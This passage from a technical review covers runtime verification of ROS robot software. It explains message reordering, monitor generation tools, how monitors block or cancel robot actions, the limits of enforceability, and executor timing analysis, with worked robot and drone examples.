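A rule about several topics can also fail because messages on different topics may not arrive in the order the nodes published them. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues noticed this with a drone's battery supervisor, a node that reads the remaining charge and reports it as healthy (above 40%), warning (30% to 40%) or critical (below 30%). Each report must match the reading it is based on.

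Suppose the battery publishes reading A at 10 milliseconds, the supervisor publishes its report B at 14, and the battery publishes another reading, C, at 50. If B arrives before A, the oracle finds no matching reading and reports a violation, even though the supervisor worked correctly.

ROSMonitoring 2.0 keeps a buffer for each topic. When every buffer contains at least one message, it sends the oracle the message with the earliest publication time, and it repeats this until a buffer is empty. For the three messages this gives:

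| Arrives | Readings in buffer | Reports in buffer | Sent to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (published at 14 ms) | none | B | nothing |
| A (published at 10 ms) | A | B | A |
| C (published at 50 ms) | C | B | B |

After sending A, the monitor can't send B immediately, because another reading published at 12 milliseconds might still be on its way. C's arrival rules this out, as long as messages on each topic arrive in the order they were published. The monitor then holds C until the next report arrives.

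Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues prove that under this assumption the oracle receives messages in the order they were published. Suppose the monitor sent a message n before a message m that was published earlier. If both are on the same topic, this contradicts the assumption. If they are on different topics, the buffer for m's topic contained a message when the monitor sent n. In the published proof, this message is m, but it could also be one that arrived before m. Either way, it was published before n, so the monitor would have sent it first.

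The proof also relies on the timestamps. If two computers' clocks differ by 20 milliseconds, the monitor can put B before A even though it follows the algorithm correctly. The printed algorithm stores each message under its publication time, so if two messages have the same time, the second overwrites the first. Identical times should be rare with a real clock but could occur in a simulator whose clock advances in steps.

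### Correct verdicts, but late

The researchers ran the battery system on ROS 1, ten times in each configuration. The supervisor also had to call a service, /SetLED, to change the drone's warning lights whenever the status changed. Without reordering, reports often reached the monitor before the corresponding readings, and every run produced frequent wrong verdicts. The runs with reordering produced no wrong verdicts.

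The drawback was a long delay, because the supervisor called /SetLED at the start and then not again until the charge fell to 40%. In between, the buffer for service requests was empty, so all the other messages piled up. The second request came with the 60th reading, after about 2.4 seconds at 25 readings a second. If a drone's battery took ten minutes to fall to 40%, the oracle would receive nothing for most of that time.

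Waiting for messages can also cause a deadlock. If the monitor filters the readings, it may hold a reading until a report arrives, while the supervisor can't publish a report until it receives the reading. The researchers avoided such deadlocks by adding an extra topic and leaving some topics out of the reordering. They plan to add timeouts, but if a message is late rather than lost, a timeout can lead the monitor to process messages out of order again.

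"ROSMonitoring 2.0" recommends reordering messages for safety-critical systems where time is not paramount, which excludes most rules for stopping a robot. A rule about a single topic, such as the speed limit, doesn't need reordering. As of 2024, the ROS 2 version could check services but not reorder messages.

### From structured English to C

Properties of this kind are easy to get wrong. Even in *ROSMonitoring 2.0*, the English version of one property says that every /SetLED request is followed by another request, but the formula correctly requires a response. In *Monitoring ROS2*, Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022) generate the formula and the monitor from the English text, so nobody has to translate it by hand.

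One example is a drone in strong wind. If a motor's current and the wind speed have both been above their limits for 10 seconds, the current must fall back to its limit within the next 10 seconds. Otherwise the drone may not have enough charge to reach its destination.

The developer enters this requirement in FRET, the tool used to formalize the inspection robot's stopping rule. FRET divides a requirement into fields, including a condition, a time limit and a response, and translates it into a formula in past-time temporal logic. Ogma, a NASA tool, turns the formula into a program in Copilot, a language for writing monitors. The Copilot compiler then produces C code with a function, `step()`, that re-evaluates the requirement and calls a handler if it finds a violation.

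Ogma also generates the ROS 2 node that contains this code. The developer supplies a file that links each variable in the requirement to a topic, here motor/current and windspeed. Whenever a message arrives on either topic, the node updates the matching variable and calls `step()`. If the requirement is violated, the node publishes an empty message on a topic reserved for that requirement.

The C code always finishes within a predictable time, whereas a ROSRV event can trigger code that has no limit on its running time. But the node only reports violations and can't block messages. It sends nothing when there is no violation, so other nodes can't distinguish a crashed monitor from a drone that is violating nothing. A regular "still running" message would fix this.

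FRET treats "for 10 seconds" as a number of steps, and the node takes a step each time a message arrives. If the two topics together carry 50 messages a second and nothing else ties steps to seconds, ten steps last only 0.2 seconds, so a brief gust would trigger the monitor. Perez and colleagues list evaluating the requirement at fixed time intervals as future work.

Ogma has had regular releases since then. According to *NASA's Ogma 1.6.0*, the ROS generator now accepts requirements from any JSON or XML file, so developers can use it without FRET. Perez Dominguez's 2025 announcement of version 1.10.0 describes Ogma as a recommended monitoring solution for Space ROS, a version of ROS for spacecraft. Debian (2026) packaged version 1.12.0 in February, and Ecosyste.ms' *hackage.haskell.org "ros" keyword* lists 1.13.0.

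### Stream equations: RTLola and TeSSLa

Some checks require more arithmetic than logic. For example, a drone that looks for people near its landing site may need to compare a detection in the camera image with an object in the LiDAR image. RTLola, a language for such comparisons, treats each input as a stream of values and defines new streams by equations.

*A ROS Adapter for RTLola* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, September 2025) describes how RTLola monitors were connected to ROS 2 and tested in flight on a six-rotor aircraft. A neural network marked people in the camera image with rectangles about three times a second. A conventional program looked for round objects, or blobs, in the LiDAR image about 20 times a second. The monitor checked whether each rectangle contained a recent blob.

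A blob has a centre (x, y) and a radius r. The horizontal part of the check is

x − r > b and x + r < b + w,

where b is the left edge of the rectangle and w its width. A blob with x = 120 and r = 10 fits into a rectangle that starts at 100 and is 40 wide, because 110 > 100 and 130 < 140. The monitor creates a separate check for each new blob and deletes it after 200 milliseconds. In temporal logic, a rule that creates and deletes its own checks would be hard to write.

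In flight, the monitor confirmed correct detections of mannequins and flagged a false one. It can't find a person whom the neural network missed, because it only checks the rectangles that the network produces. The equations that convert LiDAR coordinates into camera coordinates are accurate only within a certain range of altitudes.

The adapter subscribes to the right topics by comparing stream names with ROS message fields. By default, it also copies each publisher's quality-of-service settings to avoid a mismatch that would leave the monitor silently receiving nothing. But it ignores variable-length arrays, including the one in which ROS stores laser scan distances. On the inspection robot, another node would first have to publish the smallest distance as a single number.

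TeSSLa works similarly, on streams whose events each have their own timestamp. *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems* (2020) gives an example rule that if one stream exceeds another, a third must equal 5 two instants later. *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty* (2024) uses TeSSLa on a mobile robot to check that two values stay within a set tolerance of each other. *TeSSLa-ROS-Bridge* (Begemann, Kallwies and colleagues, 2023) connects the language to ROS.

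### RTAMT: a margin instead of yes or no

*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a library that checks properties written in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical comparisons and time intervals to the usual operators. The library computes a number called the robustness, which is positive if the property holds and negative if it doesn't. If the rule is to stay at least 5 centimetres from obstacles, the robustness distinguishes a robot that passes at 6 centimetres from one that passes at 2 metres, although both satisfy the rule.

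For "the distance is greater than 0.05", the robustness is the distance minus 0.05. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum. If the inspection robot measures distances of 0.40, 0.12 and 0.07 metres, the margins are 0.35, 0.07 and 0.02. The rule "the distance is always greater than 0.05" therefore holds with a robustness of 0.02, which means the robot came within 2 centimetres of violating it.

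The number is harder to interpret when a rule combines quantities with different units. An "or" takes the larger of two margins, so evaluating the rule "the distance is greater than 0.05 or the speed is zero" means comparing metres with metres per second. The result still has the right sign, but its size depends on the units chosen.

RTAMT waits until a deadline has passed before checking whether it was met. It rewrites "a request now leads to a grant within 5 seconds" as "if there was a request exactly 5 seconds ago, there has been a grant since". This makes the property easy to evaluate, but the verdict always comes 5 seconds after the request, even if the grant was immediate.

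RTAMT can also detect vacuous truth, which caused trouble in model checking. If the developer marks which variables are inputs, the library can calculate robustness with those inputs held fixed. In a run with no request, the rule about requests and grants then has a robustness of plus infinity, so the developer can tell that the run didn't test the rule.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tried this in simulation on Toyota's Human Support Robot, with separate properties for perception, planning, control and the whole system. When they sabotaged the planner, the planning property failed before the robot hit a desk, while the perception and control properties still held. The system-level property used the true positions of the robot and the obstacles, which a simulator provides but a real robot has to estimate.

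Even in the slowest configuration, RTAMT took about half a millisecond per sample. But its ROS node evaluates the property at a fixed rate and keeps only the latest message from each topic. If two scans arrive between evaluations, the node never checks the first. If the LiDAR fails, the node keeps checking the last distance it received, and the margin stays well above zero.

### What works with ROS 2

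The ROS interface in *RTAMT* uses rospy, the Python library for ROS 1. The core is ordinary Python, so developers could use it in ROS 2 by writing their own node to call it. The TeSSLa bridge dates from 2023, so a team should test it on its own ROS 2 release before relying on it.

| Tool | What it expresses well | Use with ROS 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ROSMonitoring | Order and timing of events, in the logic of the chosen oracle | Yes; extended to actions in November 2026 |
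| FRET, Ogma and Copilot | Requirements with conditions and deadlines, written in structured English | Yes; regular releases of Ogma into 2026 |
| RTLola | Calculations that combine several sensors | Yes; adapter from 2025 |
| TeSSLa | Comparisons between timestamped streams | Bridge from 2023, to be tested first |
| RTAMT | Numerical limits and how close the robot came to them | Library only; the ROS interface is for ROS 1 |
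| ROSRV | Code triggered by events, and access control | No |

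## What happens when a monitor blocks a message or stops a task?

A monitor needs only a correct verdict to report a violation, but to prevent one it must also leave the robot doing something safe. Blocking the offending message may not achieve that, because the result depends on what the receiving node does when the message doesn't arrive.

### Dropped messages and refused requests

Suppose the inspection robot is approaching a barrel at half a metre per second, and a monitor enforces the rule that no node may command forward motion when an obstacle is too close. The planner sends another command for half a metre per second, and the monitor drops it. The previous command was the same, so the robot keeps moving until something else stops it:

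- The drive plugin of the Gazebo simulator changes the wheel speeds only when a new message arrives. As tryan (2020) explained to a puzzled user on a ROS help forum, the simulated robot simply continues to follow the last command.
- The standard ROS 2 controller for robots that steer by driving their left and right wheels at different speeds has a timeout. According to ROS's *diff_drive_controller* page, it treats a command as stale after 0.5 seconds by default. The robot would cover 25 centimetres before it began to stop.
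- Nav2, the main navigation software for ROS 2, includes a node that smooths velocity commands. Nav2's *Velocity Smoother* page gives a default timeout of one second, after which the node sends a zero command. If this node sits between the monitor and the wheels, the robot could cover 50 centimetres.

None of these is good enough for a robot that must stop within 5 centimetres, so the monitor has to send a zero command itself, as the orchestrator in Safe-ROS does. Dropping messages works better for a speed limit. If the robot is moving at 0.8 metres per second and the monitor drops a command for 1.2, the robot stays at 0.8.

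A client that calls a ROS service could wait forever if the monitor discarded its request. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues therefore made the monitor act as the server towards the client and as the client towards the real server. If a request violates the property, the monitor returns an error to the client and never calls the server.

The monitor checks the response too, but by then the server has usually carried out the request. If the response from the drone's /SetLED service violates a property, the client receives an error although the lights have already changed. If a service moved a lift up one floor, a client that retried after such an error would move the lift twice. Where possible, developers should write the property about the request.

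### How ROSMonitoring stops an action

Hiding an action's feedback doesn't stop the action, so a monitor needs other ways to intervene, which Paltrinieri and Ferrando added to ROSMonitoring in November 2026. The developer names an action such as /navigate_to_pose once in the configuration file, and the generator creates code that intercepts its three services (for sending a goal, getting the result and cancelling) and its two topics (for feedback and status).

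Developers could already monitor the five channels separately, but the monitor could not then connect a feedback message with the request that started the task. The extension connects them by the goal's identifier. In the design for ROS 2 actions (Biggs, Perron and Loretz, 2019), the client generates this identifier in a format that makes it very unlikely that two clients choose the same one. For a service response, the monitor uses the identifier from the matching request.

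Once the server has accepted a goal and the oracle has approved the acceptance, the monitor adds the goal to its list of active goals. What it does about a violation depends on which message caused it:

| Message that violates the property | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| Request to start a goal | Tells the client that the goal was not accepted, without calling the server |
| Server's acceptance of a goal | Asks the server to cancel the goal, then tells the client that it was not accepted |
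| Feedback or status | Tries to cancel the goal or goals in the message, and suppresses the message |
| Request for the result | Returns the status "unknown" and lets the task continue |
| Result | Returns the status "aborted" |
| Request to cancel | Returns "rejected" and lets the task continue |
| Server's reply to a cancel request | Asks the server again to cancel, and returns "rejected" to the client |

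Rejecting the initial request is the safest of these, because the robot hasn't started the task. All the later interventions that stop a task rely on the server to cancel it, and Biggs and colleagues allow the server to refuse. Even when the server agrees, its reply lists only the goals it will attempt to cancel, and it may carry out shutdown steps first. The monitor waits only for this reply, so a client may learn that its goal "was not accepted" while the robot is still slowing down.

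A status message can also list several goals at once, so a violation that concerns one task can lead the monitor to cancel others.

### An arm on a moving base

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested the extension in simulation on a Husky A200, a four-wheeled base, carrying a Kinova arm with a gripper. Nav2 drove the base, and a separate package, MoveIt 2, planned the arm's movements. Nav2 doesn't check whether the arm is folded, and MoveIt 2 doesn't check whether the base is driving. The monitor enforced three rules that involve both:

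- P1: □(nav_request → (arm_stowed ∨ arm_carry))
- P2: □(arm_request → ¬navigation_active)
- P3: □(gripper_open_request → ¬navigation_active)

P1 allows a request to drive only when the arm is in one of two compact poses. In the stowed pose, the arm is folded close to the robot. In the carry pose, it can hold an object without blocking the LiDAR. The oracle recognises these poses from the arm's joint angles. P2 and P3 forbid requests to move the arm or open the gripper during navigation. The oracle sets `navigation_active` to true when Nav2 accepts a goal and to false when Nav2 reports that the goal has ended.

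In the first scenario, the robot stowed its arm and began a five-metre drive, during which a program sent MoveIt 2 a request to unfold the arm. Without monitoring, the arm unfolded while the robot was moving. With monitoring, the arm's controller never received the trajectory, and the robot drove on with its arm folded. In the second scenario, the robot carried a box, and after two metres a program sent a request to open the gripper. The robot dropped the box without monitoring but kept hold of it with monitoring.

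The monitor did this without any change to Nav2, MoveIt 2 or the controllers. But both scenarios tested only the permitted case of P1. The robot never received a request to drive with its arm extended, so these runs don't show the monitor rejecting such a request.

### A trace that satisfies all three rules

Suppose the robot is parked with its arm stowed. A program sends the arm's controller a trajectory that starts in two seconds. The controller accepts it and, according to ROS's *Trajectory Representation* page, holds the old position until the start time. One second after the first program sends the trajectory, another program sends Nav2 a request to drive.

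| Time | Event | Arm | Navigation active? | P1 to P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Request to unfold the arm | stowed | no | hold: P2 allows the request |
| 1 s | Request to drive five metres | stowed | no | hold: P1 allows the request |
| 1.1 s | Nav2 accepts the goal | stowed | yes | hold: no new request |
| 2 s | The arm starts to unfold | leaving the stowed pose | yes | hold: no new request |

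The robot is now driving with its arm unfolding, as in the unmonitored run of the first scenario, but no rule has been broken. P1 to P3 restrict only when a request arrives, not what the arm and the base do afterwards. A slow arm that has barely moved when the second request arrives would have the same effect as the delayed start.

The monitor can close the gap by keeping track of the arm's tasks as well. Let `arm_busy` be true from the moment the monitor forwards a request to move the arm until the server rejects it or reports that the task has ended. Define `gripper_busy` and `nav_busy` in the same way. The missing rule is then

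P4: □(nav_request → (¬arm_busy ∧ ¬gripper_busy))

In the trace, `arm_busy` is true at one second, so the monitor rejects the request to drive and the robot stays parked while the arm unfolds. The part about the gripper prevents a similar failure, in which the gripper starts to open just before the robot drives off with a box.

P2 and P3 should also use `nav_busy` instead of `navigation_active`, which becomes true only when Nav2 accepts the goal. If the monitor checks an arm request before then, the request would satisfy P2 even if the monitor had already forwarded the navigation request.

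With these changes, the arm and the base can never be busy at once. Both start idle, and each can become busy only through a request. The new P2 allows a request for the arm only while the base is idle, and P4 allows one for the base only while the arm is idle. This assumes that the monitor checks one request at a time and marks a task as busy before it checks the next request.

It also assumes that every command passes through the monitor. But according to ROS's *joint_trajectory_controller* page, the arm's controller accepts trajectories on an ordinary topic as well as through its action. A program that publishes on this topic can unfold the arm without sending an action goal. An empty message on the topic overrides a running action goal without aborting it, so `arm_busy` could stay true after the movement has stopped.

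The requirement behind all these rules concerns states:

□(base_moving → (arm_stowed ∨ arm_carry))

A monitor that reads the joint angles and wheel speed can check this rule regardless of what moved the arm. It would detect the violation in the trace at about two seconds. But the message that reveals the violation is a measurement, and blocking it does not fold the arm. The monitor can only cancel the navigation and wait for the robot to stop. The state rule is therefore useful as a second check behind P1 to P4, which can prevent the violation.

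Paltrinieri and Ferrando give a related example that even P4 misses. After a grasp has finished, the gripper may still be holding a fixed handle, so driving off could be unsafe even though no arm task is running. They propose combining the monitor with a state machine that describes the robot's current condition, and predicting violations that a task may cause after it starts.

### Which properties can a monitor enforce?

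Research on enforcement began with security software. In the computer scientist Fred Schneider's original model, the monitor can only terminate a program. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, while later models that suppress or insert actions can enforce more, as *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) recounts. Inserting actions is of limited help on a robot, because a monitor can insert a request to drive to the dock but can't ensure that the robot gets there.

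Even some safety properties are impossible to enforce. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two policies:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- The system must deliver on every request within three time units.

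A monitor can enforce the first policy by blocking logins until enough time has passed. It can't enforce the second, because the fourth tick after a request violates the policy if delivery hasn't happened yet, and the monitor can't stop the clock. It could refuse every request, but that would also block requests the system would have fulfilled on time.

For the same reason, no monitor can enforce a ten-minute deadline for the inspection robot's arrival.

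A monitor of this kind can enforce a property only if every violation begins with an action the monitor can block. P1 to P4 meet this condition, because only a new request can violate them. The rule about the moving base doesn't, because a joint can leave the stowed pose without any new request.

A monitor that enforces a rule about distances or angles has to act before the rule is broken. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes such an enforcer for a simulated car that must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front. The enforcer calculates how the distance will change and can suppress, delay or insert commands. When it suppresses a command, the previous one stays in force, as on a ROS topic.

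The car starts 95 metres behind and is slower than the car in front, so the gap grows. The rule's automaton permits acceleration only when the gap is above 100 metres. The faulty controller issues a command to accelerate after one second, and the enforcer delays it by 0.29 seconds, until the gap reaches 100 metres. Later the car is faster than the one in front and the gap shrinks. The controller issues only one command a second, so when the gap falls below 100 metres before the next command, the enforcer inserts one to hold the speed. At 79 metres, it suppresses another command to accelerate, then inserts one to slow down.

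Such an enforcer needs a safe option at every point. A car that is 10.1 metres behind and closing at 15 metres per second still obeys the rule, but no brake can keep it from breaking the rule a moment later. Sarwar and colleagues therefore limit the speed according to the distance:

v_safe = √(v_f² + 2k(d − 10))

Here v_f is the speed of the car in front, d is the distance to it, and k is the strongest braking, set at 6 metres per second squared. If the front car is 20 metres away and moving at 13.9 metres per second (50 kilometres per hour), the limit is about 17.7 metres per second.

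They state a general condition for enforceability, that every state that doesn't violate the property must allow some action that leads to another such state. This seems too weak as written, because their definition counts "continue as before" as an action, and that action leaves the state unchanged at the instant it occurs. Even the car at 10.1 metres therefore meets the condition. The condition would also have to require that the next state leaves enough time to act, as SOTER's rule about looking two periods ahead does.

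### When blocking is unsafe

An enforcer is sound if its output never violates the property, and transparent if it does not change behaviour that already complies. An enforcer that rejected every goal would be sound for P1 to P4. Soundness concerns only the written property, so a monitor can enforce a property correctly and still cause harm.

P3 would reject a request to open the gripper during navigation even if someone's hand were caught in it. P2 would reject a request to lower the arm as the robot drove towards a low beam. In both cases, it would be better to cancel the navigation, wait for the base to stop and then forward the request. The extension doesn't support this, so developers would have to build it themselves or write the exceptions into the properties.

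Stopping suddenly can also be dangerous. In a May 2026 discussion on the Open Robotics forum, *Stop “Ghost Commands” on Bad Wi-Fi*, one participant objected that stopping instantly isn't safe for many robots. The developer of the tool under discussion agreed that a 500-kilogram robot should slow down gradually.

For arms, ROS's *Decelerate on cancel* page warns that the default response to cancelling a trajectory, which is to hold the current position immediately, may trigger faults or cause excessive wear at high speed. Developers can instead configure a gradual stop. A joint moving at speed v with a maximum deceleration a then needs

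t = |v| / a and d = v · t / 2

to stop. At 1.5 radians per second and 3 radians per second squared, that takes half a second and 0.375 radians, or about 21 degrees. If this is the shoulder of a straight arm 80 centimetres long, the gripper travels another 30 centimetres after the controller starts to slow the joint.

Other ways of stopping an arm can make it unusable. In the forum thread *How to stop an ongoing trajectory execution in moveit2?*, a user reports halting an arm abruptly by stopping its controllers, then being unable to regain control of them, even after deactivating and reactivating them.

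Blocking one task can also start another. Nav2 navigates by calling smaller actions, including one that follows a path. If a monitor aborts that action, Nav2 may treat this as a fault and try to recover. According to Nav2's *Navigate To Pose* page, its default program can clear the obstacle maps, turn the robot by 90 degrees, wait five seconds or back up 30 centimetres. It retries the navigation up to six times. A monitor that stopped the robot because a person was standing behind it could therefore cause it to reverse. Nav2 first checks whether recovery could help with the reported error code, so the code in the monitor's artificial result affects whether recovery starts.

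Refusing a request to cancel is probably the riskiest response in the table. If a property classes the request as a violation, the monitor refuses it and the robot carries on, so properties for actions should never forbid cancelling. Even when cancelling is allowed, the monitor waits for the oracle's verdict before forwarding the request. If the oracle hangs, an operator who presses "cancel" may get no response while the robot keeps driving, so the emergency stop needs a separate path to the motors.

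## What do the checks cost in time, and can timing itself be verified?

A monitor that enforces a property delays every message it checks. Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured this delay for ROS 2 actions. It adds to the time the robot's own nodes take to react, which other researchers have tried to bound by calculation or model checking.

### A benchmark of 76,000 runs

In the benchmark, a client asks an action server for the first s Fibonacci numbers (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, ...). The server publishes the sequence so far as feedback after each new number and returns the whole sequence as the result. Paltrinieri and Ferrando varied the number of client-server pairs from 1 to 20, the number of goals per pair from 1 to 20, and s from 2 to 20.

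This gives 20 × 20 × 19 = 7,600 conditions. They ran each condition five times with the monitor and five times without it, for 76,000 runs in total. The oracle read every event and always approved it, so the results include the overhead of intercepting and sending messages but almost none from evaluating a property.

The median slowdown factor was 6.52, and half of the conditions had factors between 5.58 and 7.74. At the largest setting, the client sent 400 goals for sequences of 20 numbers. This took 0.877 seconds without the monitor and 8.766 seconds with it.

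With a single client-server pair, each goal added about 5 to 8 milliseconds, and the total grew almost in proportion to the number of goals, so the delay recurs with each goal rather than occurring once when the monitor starts. Over all the conditions, the median added time per goal rose from 5.45 milliseconds for sequences of two numbers to 16.80 for sequences of 20, or about 0.6 milliseconds for each extra number. Each extra number produces one more feedback message, so this increase is close to the 0.7 milliseconds per message estimated earlier from the 2020 tests of ROSMonitoring.

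### Why the ratio overstates the cost of a long task

At the largest setting, a Fibonacci goal took only about 2 milliseconds without the monitor, so even a small added delay multiplied its duration. If the inspection robot instead drives for 10 seconds and the navigation server publishes feedback ten times a second, the monitor checks about 100 feedback messages and a handful of others. At 0.7 milliseconds each, that comes to about 75 milliseconds, less than 1% of the task. Most of this checking doesn't slow the robot, because the wheels keep turning while the monitor checks the feedback. Only the check of the initial request delays the start of the drive.

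Paltrinieri and Ferrando warn against applying their ratios to longer actions, but conclude that the monitor needs optimising before anyone uses it for many short or frequent actions.

For safety, the longest delay to any single message matters more than the total delay. The benchmark times whole runs, so it doesn't provide this figure. The researchers used the median of five repetitions because the timings without the monitor contained occasional large spikes. A median hides spikes, and a single spike could delay a request to cancel a drive towards a barrel.

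The client also waited for each result before it sent the next goal, even when that goal was for a different server, so the test with twenty pairs never ran more than one task at a time. On a robot with an arm, navigation feedback and a request to the arm may reach the monitor together and have to share its one connection to the oracle. If 30 messages were ahead of the request, it would wait about 20 milliseconds. Paltrinieri and Ferrando plan to test concurrent goals, cancellation, late feedback and server failures.

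### Which checks need a separate oracle, and which need to wait?

A separate oracle lets the developer change the logic without changing the monitor, but every check requires a conversion to text and a round trip to the oracle. A compiled-in check, such as the RTLola monitor that Baumeister and colleagues flew or Copilot's C code, avoids both steps. RoboSC's generated supervisors add only tens of microseconds per control cycle. Paltrinieri and Ferrando plan to write a C++ monitor with a built-in oracle and compare it with the current design. A separate oracle seems better while the rules are still changing, and a compiled-in check seems better for a settled rule that every stop command has to pass through.

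ROSMonitoring's filter is synchronous, so it holds each message until the oracle returns a verdict. An asynchronous monitor would forward each message at once and check it afterwards, which would remove most of the delay but leave the monitor unable to prevent a violation. For example, if the arm must not start moving while the base is driving, the arm would begin to unfold before the monitor could cancel its task. Holding feedback messages is less useful, because the robot has already made the movement they describe.

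Developers can also check fewer messages. The three rules for the mobile arm depend on requests, Nav2's acceptance and status messages, and the arm's joint angles, but not on feedback. ROSMonitoring still lets a developer list an action's topics and services individually, so the feedback can bypass the monitor. Leaving out the feedback would remove about 100 of the checks in the 10-second drive. The developer would have to restore them for a rule about progress, such as one that cancels a drive when the robot has not moved for a minute.

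### How a stop command gets stuck behind a callback

Even a fast monitor may not stop a robot in time if the node that receives the stop command is busy. A ROS 2 node runs its code in callbacks, functions that run when a message arrives or a timer fires. A component called the executor sets their order. The default executor has a single thread, so it runs one callback at a time.

Casini, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2*, describe how it worked in the releases from Foxy (2020) to Iron:

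1. The executor asks the layers beneath it which callbacks are ready and puts them in a wait set. Each callback can appear there only once, even if several messages are waiting for it.
2. It runs the timers in the set first, then subscriptions, service requests, service replies and other events. Within each type, the callback registered first runs first.
3. Each callback runs to its end. A callback that becomes ready in the meantime stays out of the set, whatever its priority.
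4. When the set is empty, the executor asks again.

Suppose a node controls the inspection robot's motors. Its timer callback takes 4 milliseconds, and it has three subscriptions, registered in this order: `on_stop` (1 millisecond), `on_scan` (80 milliseconds) and `on_log` (15 milliseconds).

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The executor finds `on_scan` and `on_log` ready and starts `on_scan` |
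| 1 ms | A stop command arrives |
| 80 ms | `on_scan` ends, and the executor starts `on_log` |
| 95 ms | The set is empty. The executor finds the timer and `on_stop` ready, and runs the timer first |
| 99 ms | `on_stop` starts |
| 100 ms | `on_stop` ends |

The command takes effect 99 milliseconds after it arrives. At one metre per second, the robot has by then moved almost 10 centimetres, twice the distance at which it was supposed to stop. Although `on_stop` has priority over `on_log`, it ran later because it wasn't in the set.

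Queued messages can make the delay much longer. If velocity commands arrive every 50 milliseconds and the node handles one every 100, they pile up in the buffer. A buffer of ten then holds about half a second of commands, and the motors carry out old ones before the zero-velocity command. With a buffer of one, each new command replaces the one waiting.

Switching to the multi-threaded executor helps only if the developer also puts `on_stop` in its own callback group. By default, all callbacks of a node belong to one "mutually exclusive" group, which the executor runs one at a time. The ROS 2 documentation's *About Executors* page describes how to give a group a separate executor, whose thread can have a higher priority in the operating system. `on_stop` can then interrupt `on_scan`, but if the two callbacks share data, the developer has to protect it against simultaneous access.

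The executor's behaviour also depends on the ROS 2 release. Up to Dashing, timers didn't have to wait for the set to empty, and Casini and colleagues describe a move in Jazzy towards running callbacks in order of arrival. Upgrading ROS 2 can therefore change when a robot stops, even if the robot's own code is unchanged. ROSCon's *Executors in ROS 2* also lists an EventsExecutor, which doesn't use a wait set.

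### Calculating the longest delay

Response-time analysis replaces such timelines with a bound that covers every possible timing of the messages. It usually applies to a chain of callbacks, such as those between a laser scan and a wheel command. *Timing Analysis and Priority-driven Enhancements of ROS 2 Multi-threaded Executors* (2024) defines a chain's response time as the time from when its first callback becomes ready until its last callback finishes.

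Casini and other researchers published the first such analysis for ROS 2 in 2019. It needs three inputs:

- **Execution times:** the longest time each callback can take.
- **Arrival curves:** η(Δ), the largest number of times a callback can become ready in any interval of length Δ. If scans arrive at least 100 milliseconds apart, an interval of 250 milliseconds contains at most three.
- **Processor supply:** sbf(Δ), the least processor time that the operating system gives the executor in any interval of length Δ.

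The analysis searches for the release time that makes each callback finish as late as possible. Its basic form then adds the results along the chain.

A simple version of the calculation for the node above assumes that the executor has a processor to itself and that no older message is waiting for the same callback. In the worst case, the stop command arrives just too late for a round in which all four callbacks run, which takes 4 + 1 + 80 + 15 = 100 milliseconds. In the next round, only the timer callback runs before `on_stop`, so `on_stop` finishes after 100 + 4 + 1 = 105 milliseconds. `on_log` runs last in both rounds, so it may take 200 milliseconds to finish.

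Later work bounds two other quantities. The maximum reaction time is the longest delay between an external event, such as an obstacle appearing, and the robot's response. The maximum data age is the greatest possible age of the sensor data used to produce a command. Casini and colleagues report a proof that the two are equal once the system has warmed up. They also describe an optimiser that chose executors, priorities and timer periods for the software of an autonomous racing car. It lowered the calculated bound on the delay by up to 50.2% and the longest measured delay by 19.8%.

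This literature assumes nodes written in C++, so its timing bounds don't carry over to the Python monitors that ROSMonitoring generates. For ROS 1, Casini and colleagues found mainly measurements and workarounds instead of provable bounds. Safe-ROS runs on ROS 1, so the requirement that its inspection robot stop "immediately" would be hard to verify with such bounds without moving the software to ROS 2.

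### Timed automata with values from a real run

Uppaal, the model checker used to check the deadlines of vehicle platoons, can also explore the possible schedules of a ROS 2 node. *Pattern-Based Verification of ROS 2 Nodes using UPPAAL*, by Dust, Gu and colleagues, provides reusable timed automata for callbacks and for two versions of the single-threaded executor. The developer fills in the execution times, release times and buffer sizes. The automata represent only when a callback becomes ready and how long it runs, not what it computes.

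Dust and colleagues compared the models with a real test node whose callbacks each took half a second. In one scenario, a timer fired six times, once every 1.3 seconds. The older executor ran the timer's callback six times, but the newer one ran it only four times because a timer's buffer holds one release, so two were lost. Uppaal detected the overflow. If that callback checked the distance to obstacles, the robot would skip two of its six checks.

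The longest delays in the model equalled the measured ones for every callback except one. The exception was the timer with the older executor, for which Uppaal gave 1.0 second and the real run took 0.9. Two events could occur in either order, and only one order occurred in the real run.

Filling in a model's values by hand is slow and invites mistakes. *A model-based approach to automation of formal verification of ROS 2-based systems* (Dust, Gu and colleagues, 2025) takes them from a recording made with ROS2_tracing, a tool that logs when each callback starts and ends. The researchers' software turns the recording into Uppaal code for checking buffers and the delays of single callbacks. They added a second type of model for the delay along a whole chain of callbacks, but did the last translation steps for it by hand.

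In its first test, on a design whose delays Teper and colleagues had calculated in 2022, the chain model matched all eight results. In one chain, the sensor's timer has a period of 360 milliseconds, its callback takes 10, and all callbacks together take 180. The sensor contributes 360 − 10 + 2 × 180 = 710 milliseconds, and each of the four later callbacks adds 180, for a total of 1,430. (The paper's text gives 360, twice the sum, for each later callback, but the published total is consistent only with 180.) Uppaal does little more here than add up precomputed delays, so the match shows that the automata encode the earlier formulas, not that a running robot stays within the calculated delay.

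Dust and colleagues then applied the chain model to the Autoware reference system, a benchmark that imitates part of a self-driving car's LiDAR software. The bounds for four chains ranged from 134 to 399 milliseconds. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers about 4 metres in 399 milliseconds.

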